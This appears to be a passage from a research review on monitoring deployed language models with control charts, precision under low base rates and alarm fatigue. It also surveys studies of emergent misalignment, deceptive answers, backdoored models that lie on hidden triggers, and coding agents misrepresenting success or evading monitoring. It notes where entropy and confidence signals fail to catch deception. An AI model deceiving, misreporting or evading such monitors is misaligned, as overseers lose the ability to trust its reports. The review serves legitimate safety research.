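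Franck and colleagues advise finding the cause of an alarm before fitting a new correction curve, since the model may have changed or may be receiving inputs that nobody prepared it for.

For a chatbot, the delay depends on how quickly someone can check its answers. At 10 checked answers a day, collecting 28 to 43 outcomes takes roughly three to four days.

### Drift within a long conversation

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested control charts on language models whose accuracy was known at every turn. The models had 100-turn conversations about topics such as budgets and warehouse stock, and each turn reported new events and asked a question with an exact answer. When the models worked from the full transcript, accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after turn 20, even in conversations where the questions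 never got harder. When a program replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy stayed between 65 and 71 percent over turns 21 to 100.

Measures that can be computed without the right answer gave little sign of the collapse. For GPT-4o-mini, a score for the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as accuracy fell. A coherence score, which uses a separate model to check for contradictions between successive reasoning steps, fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. The model had adopted a wrong count and was reasoning consistently from it. The decline also began on the first turn, so a control chart would have had no sound baseline.

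Şenol therefore tested the charts on the conversations with correct summaries, where accuracy changed only when the questions became harder or easier on a schedule. Şenol took the rules and thresholds from GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B.

| Rule | Model | Alarm within 33 turns of a change | Alarm with no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on accuracy | Llama-3 70B | 6 of 18 | – |
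| CUSUM on accuracy | Gemma 3 12B | 1 of 18 | – |
| Threshold on coherence | Llama-3 70B | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Threshold on coherence | Gemma 3 12B | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

The CUSUM missed most of the changes, even though it used data on which answers were right. The coherence rule doesn't need that data and caught more of the changes, but for Llama it raised an alarm in 61 percent of the conversations where something had changed and in half of those where nothing had.

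The CUSUM failed partly because of its design. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, and some of the changes came at turn 34. Şenol later tried a CUSUM on the unaveraged scores, with turns 1 to 30 as the reference. The accuracy chart detected 14 of 18 changes for Llama and 15 for Gemma. The coherence chart detected only 5 for Llama and 8 for Gemma, usually later than the accuracy chart did.

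The larger problem is that one conversation contains too little data. Şenol calculated the smallest drop from 80 percent accuracy that an average over 20 turns would detect four times out of five, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Şenol then simulated the actual detectors.

| Conversations pooled | Smallest detectable drop, one check | Same, with 67 checks | Simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
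| 1 | 24 points | 38 points | about 50 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points | 10 points |

The real changes were between 10 and 30 points, too small to detect reliably in a single conversation. When Şenol pooled six conversations at a time, a CUSUM on accuracy detected every scheduled pattern of change in both models. But only four pooled streams, two per model, had no change, and one of them gave a false alarm, so the false alarm rate is still unknown. Şenol did not record token probabilities, so output entropy is untested in this setting.

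Pooling works if the conversations change together, as they would after a faulty release. If a single agent begins to misbehave partway through a long task, the operator can chart only that agent's readings.

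## What do false alarms cost when failures are rare?

When only a few responses in every 10,000 are misaligned, most of what a monitor flags will be harmless, even if the monitor is fairly accurate. Suppose a model gives a million responses a day and 100 of them are misaligned. A monitor that scores each response with a recall of 40 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent would flag 40 of the misaligned responses and miss 60. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 40 of the 10,039 flags, or 0.4 percent, would be correct.

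If a person needs five minutes to review a flag, one day's flags take about 840 hours, which is a day's work for more than 100 people. Reviewers spend about 21 hours for each misaligned response they find.

If a company can review only 500 flags a day and picks them at random, it will see about two of the 40 correct ones, so its recall in practice is 2 percent. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the same problem in computer security, defines alert fatigue partly by the share of alerts that nobody investigates. In this example, that share is 95 percent.

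### Precision and prevalence

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and prevalence is the share of all responses that are misaligned. If π is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When failures are rare, precision depends much more on the false positive rate than on recall. In the example, raising recall from 40 to 100 percent lifts precision only from 0.4 to 1 percent. Keeping recall at 40 percent and cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent lifts precision to 3.8 percent. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.004 percent, or one false alarm per 25,000 harmless responses.

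People often judge a test by its error rates and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through a case with similar numbers. A small computer network produces a million log records a day and suffers two attacks, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that catches all 20 of those records needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70 percent of them at the same false positive rate, 58 percent of its alarms are still real.

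In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) argues that the warning still applies. The effect of a low base rate can surprise even specialists. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They later traced the excess to the base rate.

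Some misaligned behavior is much more common than 1 in 10,000. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success and of evading monitoring, each in around 2 percent of sessions. At that prevalence, 45 percent of the flags from a monitor with the same 40 percent recall and 1 percent false positive rate would be correct. A statistic that raises too many false alarms to be useful for finding rare sabotage might therefore be practical for finding agents that exaggerate their results.

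AUROC does not depend on how common failures are, so a monitor with a higher AUROC can still have lower precision, meaning that more of its flags are false alarms. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) compared AI monitors with a filter based on a short formula on 4,200 decisions, about 12 percent of which were violations. The AI monitors had the higher AUROC, 0.96 against 0.90, but only 72 to 74 percent of their flags were correct, compared with 98 percent for the filter. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while precision depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores.

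The filter's 98 percent precision would fall sharply if violations were much rarer. If its recall was about 80 percent, its false positive rate must have been about 0.2 percent. At those rates, with one violation in 10,000 decisions, only 3 or 4 percent of its flags would be correct.

### When a flag is worth acting on

Low precision can be acceptable if a miss costs far more than a false alarm. Let q be the probability that a response is misaligned, given its score. Acting on a harmless response costs C_F, and failing to act on a misaligned one costs C_M. Acting pays on average when

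q × C_M > (1 − q) × C_F

Bayes' rule connects q to the prevalence. It gives the odds as q/(1 − q) = L × π/(1 − π), where L is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more often misaligned responses get such a score than harmless ones do. Combining the two expressions gives the decision rule: act when

L > (C_F / C_M) × (1 − π)/π

If 100 in a million responses are misaligned, there are 9,999 harmless responses for each misaligned one. The monitor flags 40 percent of misaligned responses and 1 percent of harmless ones, so it raises about 250 false alarms for each misaligned response it catches. Acting on a flag is therefore worthwhile only if missing a misaligned response is at least 250 times as bad as a false alarm.

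The costs depend on what the operator does after an alarm. Xie lists options ranging from recalibration and human review to suspending a feature. The table applies the rule to four ways of handling a single flagged response. The dollar figures are invented, and the cost of a miss is the harm the action would have prevented.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio needed |
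|---|---|---|---|
| Log the transcript for later study | $0.001 | $10 | 1 |
| Send it to an AI judge | $0.05 | $100 | 5 |
| Have a person review it the next day | $5 | $500 | 100 |
| Block the response | $50 | $1,000 | 500 |

A flag with a likelihood ratio of 40 justifies logging a response and sending it to an AI judge, but not human review or blocking. Logging requires a ratio of only 1, so it is worthwhile for an average response, whether or not it is flagged.

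Higher scores are stronger evidence, so an operator could set a separate threshold for each action. But with a weak statistic, scores may never reach the stricter thresholds. Suppose harmless and misaligned responses have scores that follow bell curves of equal width, and misaligned responses score one standard deviation higher on average. A response x standard deviations above the harmless mean then has a likelihood ratio of exp(x − 0.5). The ratio reaches 5 at 2.1 standard deviations, and 13 percent of misaligned responses and 1.7 percent of harmless ones score above that. It reaches 500 only at 6.7 standard deviations, and almost no misaligned response scores that high.

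A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If an AI judge with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate reads the 10,039 flagged responses, it will flag 36 misaligned responses and about 100 harmless ones. A person can review those in 11 hours. If the two checks make independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply, giving 40 × 90 = 3,600. The errors often won't be independent, because a strange but harmless request can mislead both checks.

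*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example from customer service, where a model drafts replies and a senior agent can check them before they go out. An error that reaches the customer costs $50, a false alarm costs $0.42, and 2 percent of drafts contain errors. Under the decision rule, a draft is then worth checking if its likelihood ratio is at least 0.41. The company should check even an average draft, because sending it unchecked has an expected loss of $1, which is more than the cost of a false alarm. If only one draft in 10,000 contained an error and the costs stayed the same, the threshold would be 84.

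Interrupting a model while it is working can make it less accurate. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), flagging a sound reasoning step to Llama 3.1 8B reduced its accuracy by 13 or 23 percentage points, depending on the prompt. About 56 to 59 percent of the monitor's flags therefore had to be correct before interruptions improved accuracy overall. Reasoning errors may be common enough for a monitor to reach that precision. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses, a monitor would reach 56 percent precision only if it were about 12,700 times as likely to flag a failure as to flag any other response.

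*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection* recommends accepting more false positives, and having analysts sift through them, rather than risking missed attacks. The decision rule supports this when a break-in would be very expensive and there are enough analysts to check the flags. With too few analysts, each extra false alarm takes up time they could have spent on a flag that might have been correct.

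An alarm about the whole model can cost more than any flag on a single response, since the operator may have to retrain or replace the model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5 percent over the whole life of the system. This is much stricter than a long in-control average run length (ARL), which still allows repeated false alarms. The method needs some correctly labeled cases at every step, which it combines with a larger number of model-generated labels.

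### Dilution in averages

An operator who charts an average avoids reviewing individual flags, but rare failures barely move the average. Suppose a fraction e of responses becomes misaligned, and each of those shifts the statistic by d standard deviations. The average then moves by e × d standard deviations. The standard error of an average of n independent responses is 1/√n standard deviations, so

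shift in standard errors = e × d × √n

If one response in 1,000 is misaligned and d is 0.5, a shift of three standard errors requires 36 million responses (√n = 6,000), which takes 36 days at a million responses a day. If one in 10,000 is misaligned, it requires 3.6 billion responses, which takes almost ten years at the same rate.

Harmless changes affect more responses than misaligned behavior does. If 2 percent of traffic switches to a task on which the statistic is one standard deviation higher, the average moves by two standard errors with 10,000 responses. With 36 million, it moves by 120 standard errors, compared with three for the misaligned behavior. Measured in standard errors, both shifts grow with √n, so the harmless one is 40 times larger at any sample size. More data makes both easier to detect but not easier to tell apart. To keep the effect of harmless changes smaller than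 the misaligned signal, the operator would have to hold the task mix steady, or measure it, to within 0.05 percent of traffic.

Daily flag counts have the same problem. In the original example, harmless responses alone produce about 10,000 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 100. The 100 misaligned responses produce 39 more flags than 100 harmless ones would. That is 0.4 standard deviations, so the operator would need about 59 days of counts for the increase to reach three standard errors. If a change in traffic raised the false positive rate from 1.00 to 1.01 percent, it would add 100 flags a day and hide this increase.

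An average works best when failures are concentrated in one kind of request and the operator tracks that kind separately. Suppose all 100 misaligned responses are answers to tax questions, which make up 10,000 of the million requests. For tax questions, e is then 0.01. If d is 0.5, a day's average for that group moves by half a standard error, compared with a twentieth for all traffic. A chart for tax questions alone would reach three standard errors in 36 days instead of ten years. But nobody knows in advance where a failure will appear, so the operator would need a separate chart for every kind of request.

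### Many charts at once

False alarms add up across charts. A three-sigma Shewhart chart with hourly readings gives a false alarm about once every 370 hours. With 100 independent charts, such as ten statistics for each of ten tasks, there would be an average of one every 3.7 hours, or six or seven a day.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable rate of false alarms by the number of charts. To get one false alarm per 370 hours from all 100 charts together, the operator lowers each chart's hourly probability of a false alarm from 0.0027 to 0.000027. This widens the limits from 3 to 4.2 standard deviations. The table shows the average time a chart takes to detect a shift in its own mean.

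| Shift, in standard deviations | Limits at 3σ | Limits at 4.2σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 hours | about 1,450 hours (60 days) |
| 2 | 6 hours | 72 hours |
| 3 | 2 hours | 9 hours |

Reducing false alarms delays detection much less with CUSUM charts. Making false alarms 100 times rarer adds only about nine hours (ln 100/0.5) to the delay for a one-sigma shift, increasing it from about 10 hours to about 20. An operator with many charts therefore has a strong reason to use CUSUMs, at least for changes that persist.

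Bonferroni limits can also be wider than necessary. Statistics such as entropy and perplexity tend to rise and fall together, so their false alarms often occur in the same hour and need only one investigation. If the 100 charts were ten groups of ten identical charts, limits of 3.6 standard deviations would be enough.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure caps the expected share of alarms that are false. It relaxes the control limits when many charts look unusual at once, which suits it to detecting a faulty release that affects everything. When only one chart moves, its control limit is the same as under Bonferroni.

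None of these corrections reduces alarms about real but harmless changes. If a new class of customers triggers alarms on 30 charts, all 30 alarms are statistically correct, but someone still has to explain them.

### Alarm fatigue

False alarms take time to review, and people who receive many of them may start to ignore alarms. Axelsson predicted that a security officer would learn to disregard a system whose alarms were mostly false, even when there were few enough to check.

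In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) studied false alarms in hospitals. They recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Nurses with research training checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems and found that 88.8 percent were false. One patient accounted for 45 percent of the checked alarms, so the share that were false might differ considerably in another month.

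Bad settings caused some of the excess alarms. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130, which nobody adjusted. The monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days. An operator who keeps comparing outputs against an old reference period after a harmless model update creates the same kind of problem.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* tested whether nurses respond more slowly after alarms that required no action. Researchers at a children's hospital filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They timed the nurses' responses to new alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, and counted how many nonactionable alarms the same patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours. The response times below are estimates from the study's statistical model.

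| Alarms requiring no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, the delay came mainly from the slowest responses. Nurses answered three-quarters of alarms within 18 minutes in the first group and within 58 minutes in the last, but the median response time did not rise steadily. This pattern fits alarm fatigue, but the sample was too small to adjust for workload, and nurses with the sickest patients may have both been busier and heard more alarms.

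People can still respond quickly to alarms they recognize as serious. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), a later study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, found that less than 1 percent of alarms required action. HealthDay reports that half of the 11,745 alarms took 10.4 minutes or more to address, but that nurses reached the 50 critical ones in about a minute on average.

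Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found a similar difference in three Swedish emergency departments, which had 396,011 alarms in two months. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took about 21 seconds longer to confirm low-severity alarms, but less than one second longer to confirm high-severity ones. An alarm about average entropy has no label comparable to a heart monitor's "cardiac arrest," because the same rise in entropy could come from sabotage or from a new group of users.

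Computer security is a closer match for rare failures. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyzed 115 million alerts recorded over four years at a supercomputing center, where analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 percent of the alerts were associated with successful attacks, and another 27 percent came from failed attacks. At least 49 percent were correct detections of activity with a legitimate explanation, such as a security test the center had arranged. These alerts are the equivalent of benign shift.

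Yang and colleagues found that, despite the large number of alerts, only seven of the 11 successful attacks in those years had triggered any. For two of those seven, the evidence came from incident reports because the alert logs were missing. In the case of one compromised account, only 22 of the 163,878 alerts were relevant.

Reviewers also misjudge some of the alarms they do read. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 security center employees real alarms from their workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm indicated a real security problem in 83 percent of cases. If reviewers were that accurate on both the misaligned and the harmless responses flagged in the original example, they would recognize 33 of the 40 misaligned responses but also label about 1,700 harmless ones as misaligned. After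 840 hours of work, only about 2 percent of the responses they labeled misaligned would actually be misaligned.

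## Do misaligned models and deceptive answers show distinctive entropy or confidence?

Output statistics can reveal misaligned behavior only if the behavior changes them. Researchers have looked for such changes in models they trained to misbehave and in individual deceptive answers from ordinary models. Entropy and token probability often change, but they rise in some cases and fall in others. Asking a model how likely its answer is to be true has usually worked better, though some models report high confidence in false answers.

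### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 a team led by Jan Betley fine-tuned chat models, including GPT-4o, to write code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful and toxic answers to questions unrelated to code. The team used the term "emergent misalignment" for general misconduct that results from narrow training on bad examples. It did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the users in the examples had requested for educational purposes.

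A misaligned model may still behave normally most of the time. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on bad medical advice and asked it eight questions unrelated to medicine, 100 times each. About 9 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. A monitor that tracks averages should be most likely to catch a model like this, because fine-tuning can shift the entropy of every response, including the harmless ones.

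### Entropy after training on insecure code

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model from Alibaba. The base version is a raw text predictor, the instruct version was trained further to be a well-behaved assistant, and the misaligned version is the instruct version fine-tuned on insecure code. Giordani ran all three over 400 existing answers from each of nine datasets and averaged the per-token entropy, in nats.

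| Text | Base | Instruct | Misaligned | Rise from instruct to misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless code | 1.44 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| True answers to factual questions | 2.19 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 0.26 |
| Answers to general instructions | 1.98 | 1.11 | 1.38 | 0.27 |
| Helpful conversation | 1.56 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 0.20 |
| Insecure code | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Instructions for causing harm | 1.48 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 0.11 |
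| Replies to harmful requests | 2.13 | 1.35 | 1.57 | 0.22 |
| Openly hateful answers | 1.25 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| Subtly offensive remarks | 2.11 | 1.30 | 1.60 | 0.30 |

Entropy rose on all nine datasets, by an average of 0.24 nats on the four harmless ones and 0.17 on the five harmful ones. On each dataset, the fine-tuning reversed 25 to 44 percent of the entropy drop from the base version to the instruct version. Giordani concludes that training on insecure code weakens the earlier assistant training instead of adding a new kind of behavior.

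One example links the rise in entropy to harmful content. When the text began "I wish I could," the instruct version put most of its probability on a few words such as "help" and "provide." The base and misaligned versions spread theirs over more words, including "control" and "erase." But entropy depends only on how the probability is spread, so it would have risen just as much if the additional words had been "travel" and "learn."

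Perplexity fell on all nine datasets even as entropy rose, because the misaligned version gave the existing answers a higher total log-probability than the instruct version did. For insecure code, the average total rose from −105 to −18. The two measures could move in opposite directions because people and other models had written the answers. The table therefore doesn't show how entropy would change in the misaligned model's own responses, which a deployed monitor would measure.

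The entropy table also lacks a harmless fine-tuned model for comparison. The best one would be a model trained on the educational version of the insecure code, because the two training sets contain identical answers but only the insecure set causes emergent misalignment. If that model's entropy rose by the same amount, the rise would be a sign of fine-tuning in general. Giordani used the educational examples only in a different test, where they often pushed the instruct version's parameters in different or opposing directions from the insecure examples.

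These measurements therefore show that the model changed, but not that it became misaligned. The changes are also modest compared with the differences among Jin and colleagues' mathematics models, which came from ordinary training choices.

### A misaligned model with lower entropy

In another experiment, harmful fine-tuning lowered entropy. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 22,000 examples that chose the unethical option in a moral dilemma. To test whether this made the model more inclined to deceive, they showed it pairs of its own responses, one deceptive and one not, and asked which it would be more likely to produce. On one set of scenarios, it picked the deceptive response 74 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the original model judging its own pairs.

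Asad and colleagues measured entropy in text that the models generated themselves. Under neutral instructions, it fell from 1.11 to 0.92 nats on one benchmark, from 1.22 to 1.08 on a second and from 1.05 to 0.95 on a third. The responses also became 21 to 31 percent shorter. Shorter responses tend to have higher average entropy, so length alone probably doesn't explain the fall. The researchers attribute it to a broad change in how the model writes that isn't specific to deception.

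The two experiments used different models, training data and kinds of text, so we can't tell which of these differences made entropy rise in the first model and fall in the second. An alarm for changes in only one direction would have missed one of the models. A control chart with upper and lower limits could catch both, but it would also raise an alarm after any harmless fine-tuning that moved entropy as far.

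*TAME* suggests that fine-tuning can make words of assurance more likely, which may be one reason misaligned answers need not look uncertain. Masud and Parvez scored every token in their bad medical advice by how much fine-tuning had raised its log-probability. The highest-scoring 5 percent of all tokens accounted for about a third of the total increase across tokens that became more likely. In a Llama model, words such as "completely," "perfectly" and "safe" were common among the highest-scoring tokens, and medical terms were rare.

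Masud and Parvez then trained new models on the same text but ignored the 40 percent of tokens with the highest scores when updating the parameters. These models gave misaligned answers 0.4 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Ignoring a random 40 percent of tokens made almost no difference. Results were similar for a Qwen model, but the emphasis on words of assurance largely disappeared there after the researchers allowed for how rare each token was.

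This evidence is preliminary, since Masud and Parvez ran each version of the training once, on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Confident vocabulary is also different from low entropy, because a model may put nearly all its probability on describing a treatment as safe and still split that probability between "perfectly safe" and "completely safe."

### An experiment on deceptive answers

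Most of *Confidently Deceptive* concerns single answers. Asad and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7-Flash on items from three benchmarks: 100 two-option moral dilemmas from ThoughtCrime, 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench that give the model some motive to mislead (such as a sales target), and 334 items from MASK about known facts and requests for disinformation. The models answered each item under five sets of instructions.

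| Condition | What the instructions request |
|---|---|
| Neutral | A reasoned answer |
| Persuasive | The answer the model believes is correct, delivered persuasively |
| Plain falsehood | A factually incorrect answer, stated plainly |
| Credible falsehood | A factually incorrect answer that appears honest |
| Inflated falsehood | A factually incorrect answer that appears honest, with maximum certainty |

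After each answer, the model rated it on two ten-step scales, belief and commitment. Belief is how likely the answer is to be correct, and commitment is how firmly the model could defend it if challenged. The two usually agree for an honest speaker, but a liar can defend a claim firmly without believing it. In one DeceptionBench scenario, Qwen had to advertise a counterfeit luxury item. It proposed wording that would imply the item was genuine without naming the brand, and rated its answer 0.75 for commitment and 0.05 for belief.

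An AI judge, GPT-5-Nano, labeled each response as deceptive or not after reading the question, the model's reasoning and the answer, but not the two ratings. Many of the scenarios in DeceptionBench and MASK invite deception, so under neutral instructions the judge labeled 47 percent of Qwen's responses on DeceptionBench and 27 percent on MASK as deceptive. On ThoughtCrime, it labeled almost no responses as deceptive unless the instructions asked for a falsehood.

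These labels are imperfect. GPT-5-Nano flagged 89 percent of the responses that human annotators considered deceptive, and the annotators agreed on 94 percent of the responses it flagged. But three other AI judges agreed with it on only 70 to 82 percent of a separate sample.

### Entropy when the instructions ask for a falsehood

The next table shows the change in average entropy (in nats) when the same model answered the same items under other instructions instead of neutral ones.

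| Model | Condition | ThoughtCrime | DeceptionBench | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Persuasive | −0.051 | −0.044 | +0.024 |
| Qwen | Plain falsehood | −0.135 | −0.452 | +0.125 |
| Qwen | Credible falsehood | −0.055 | −0.003 | +0.037 |
| Qwen | Inflated falsehood | −0.070 | −0.052 | +0.023 |
| GPT-OSS | Persuasive | +0.034 | +0.029 | +0.002 |
| GPT-OSS | Plain falsehood | +0.155 | +0.146 | +0.098 |
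| GPT-OSS | Credible falsehood | +0.226 | +0.140 | +0.094 |
| GPT-OSS | Inflated falsehood | +0.181 | +0.106 | +0.086 |
| GLM | Persuasive | −0.013 | −0.013 | +0.003 |
| GLM | Plain falsehood | +0.042 | −0.008 | +0.004 |
| GLM | Credible falsehood | +0.073 | +0.006 | +0.024 |
| GLM | Inflated falsehood | +0.083 | +0.007 | +0.033 |

GPT-OSS's entropy rose under every request for a falsehood on every benchmark. The smallest of these increases was at least twice the largest increase under the request for an honest but persuasive answer. If all models behaved this way, rising entropy would be some evidence of lying.

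Qwen's entropy fell by 0.452 nats on DeceptionBench but rose by 0.125 nats on MASK when the model was instructed to state a plain falsehood. Both figures need caution because the MASK run covered only 99 of the 334 items, and Asad and colleagues appear to exclude both runs from their summary of comparable results.

In ThoughtCrime's cleaner comparison, asking for a falsehood lowered Qwen's entropy but raised that of GPT-OSS and GLM. A threshold set using GPT-OSS would flag high entropy, so it would treat Qwen's falsehoods as safer than its honest answers. Even a monitor designed for Qwen would have trouble distinguishing credible falsehoods from honest persuasive answers, because both lowered entropy by about the same amount (0.055 and 0.051 nats).

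The result also depends on which tokens the average includes. These figures cover the whole response, which is mostly reasoning. Asad and colleagues separately measured the average probability of the tokens in the final answer, where they could locate it. On ThoughtCrime, Qwen's average for the final answer fell from 0.97 under neutral instructions to 0.85 for plain falsehoods, while its average for the whole response rose from 0.63 to 0.67.

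An operator might therefore want to monitor only the final answer. That would have helped with Qwen on ThoughtCrime, but not with GPT-OSS, where the evidence of falsehood was in the rest of the response and the average for the final answer barely moved, from 0.975 to 0.967.

### Token probability compared with stated belief

A deployed model is rarely told explicitly to lie, so the more relevant test uses only the neutral and persuasive conditions. Asad and colleagues measured how well different scores separated the responses labeled deceptive from the rest, and the table gives the AUROCs. Token probability is the average probability of the tokens the model wrote, and is closely related to perplexity. ThoughtCrime is missing from the table because it produced almost no deception in these conditions.

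| Warning sign | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK | GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | GPT-OSS, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stated belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 | 0.600 | 0.677 |
| Low commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 | 0.504 | 0.543 |
| Low token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 | 0.754 | – |

For Qwen and GLM, stated belief was the best of the three measures every time. The difference matters most when the operator can tolerate few false alarms. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with a false positive rate of 1 percent would catch about 26 percent of Qwen's deceptive responses on DeceptionBench using stated belief (AUROC 0.884), but only about 2.5 percent using token probability (AUROC 0.603).

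GPT-OSS is again the exception, because on DeceptionBench its token probabilities separated deceptive responses from others better than its stated belief did, though this result rests on only 33 deceptive responses. Token probability also did well for GPT-OSS when Asad and colleagues pooled all five conditions, with AUROCs of 0.83 on ThoughtCrime and 0.86 on DeceptionBench. For GLM on DeceptionBench, the pooled AUROC was 0.40, so deceptive responses tended to have higher token probabilities than the rest. The pooled AUROCs partly measure which instructions the model received.

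Commitment was a weaker warning sign than belief because models can raise it when instructed to. Asking Qwen for inflated rather than credible falsehoods raised its average commitment to its deceptive answers on ThoughtCrime from 0.44 to 0.85, while its stated belief stayed below 0.1. Across all three models and benchmarks, the same change in instructions moved the average token probability of deceptive responses by at most 0.012, so a model can sound much more certain while its token probabilities barely change.

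Annotators compared pairs of deceptive responses to the same prompt without seeing their commitment ratings. In 37 of 47 choices, they said the response with the higher rating was more likely to influence them. The deceptive responses that would do the most harm therefore don't look hesitant.

A model's low belief in its answer could simply reflect an instruction to give a false one. To check this, the researchers showed each model the original question and its own answer in a new conversation, without the earlier instructions, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Qwen and GLM gave average ratings of 0.16 to 0.56 to answers that had been deceptive under neutral instructions, and 0.77 to 0.81 to the others. Asking the models therefore still recovered much of the information, even though token probabilities contained little of it.

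Measuring stated belief takes more compute than measuring entropy because the model has to write a rating for each response, but it doesn't require access to token probabilities. However, a model may report low belief even when it is guessing honestly, and the AUROCs don't separately measure how well the ratings distinguish lies from honest mistakes. A model that deceives its users about a product might also give its operator a false rating, and Asad and colleagues did not test models trained to misreport their belief.

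### Models trained to give false answers

Fine-tuning can leave a model confident in its false answers. LiarsBench, a published set of tests for lie detectors, includes models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes them tend to answer yes-or-no questions incorrectly. The trigger is an irrelevant detail in the message (a woman's first name, an informal greeting or a time in the morning), and without it the models answer normally. Asad and colleagues studied the six combinations of model and trigger that worked reliably enough, with 200 ordinary and 200 triggered questions for each.

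| Model and trigger | Wrong answers when triggered | Stated belief in wrong answers | Token probability, right answers without trigger | Token probability, wrong answers with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, name | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B, time | 80.0% | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, greeting | 72.5% | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, time | 96.5% | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
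| Qwen2.5 72B, name | 94.0% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, greeting | 59.5% | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

In five of the six cases, token probability separated wrong answers from right ones, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.98. It often did better than stated belief, as for Gemma with the time trigger, where token probability had an AUROC of 0.98 and stated belief had 0.81. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a statistic that takes almost no extra compute can detect trained misconduct.

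The sixth case is Qwen with the name trigger. Commitment, stated belief and token probability were about as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones. Their AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, so none was much better than guessing. Thorough training may have contributed, since Qwen answered 94 percent of triggered questions wrongly. But Llama with the time trigger was wrong even more often, and token probability still detected its wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.84.

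Detection would also be harder for an operator than for the researchers, who compared wrong answers to triggered questions with right answers to ordinary ones, all short and of the same kind. An operator who didn't know about the backdoor would have to notice a token probability of 0.80 instead of 0.88 in traffic where token probabilities already differ by more than that between stories and bug fixes.

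### Log-probabilities and trained liars

A detector can also use token probabilities from the model's answers to follow-up questions. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested a detector of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute. It follows the suspect answer with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and records the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" for each one. A small classifier, trained on examples of lying and honest conversations, converts these 50 numbers into a score. The idea is that a model that has just lied may answer even irrelevant questions differently.

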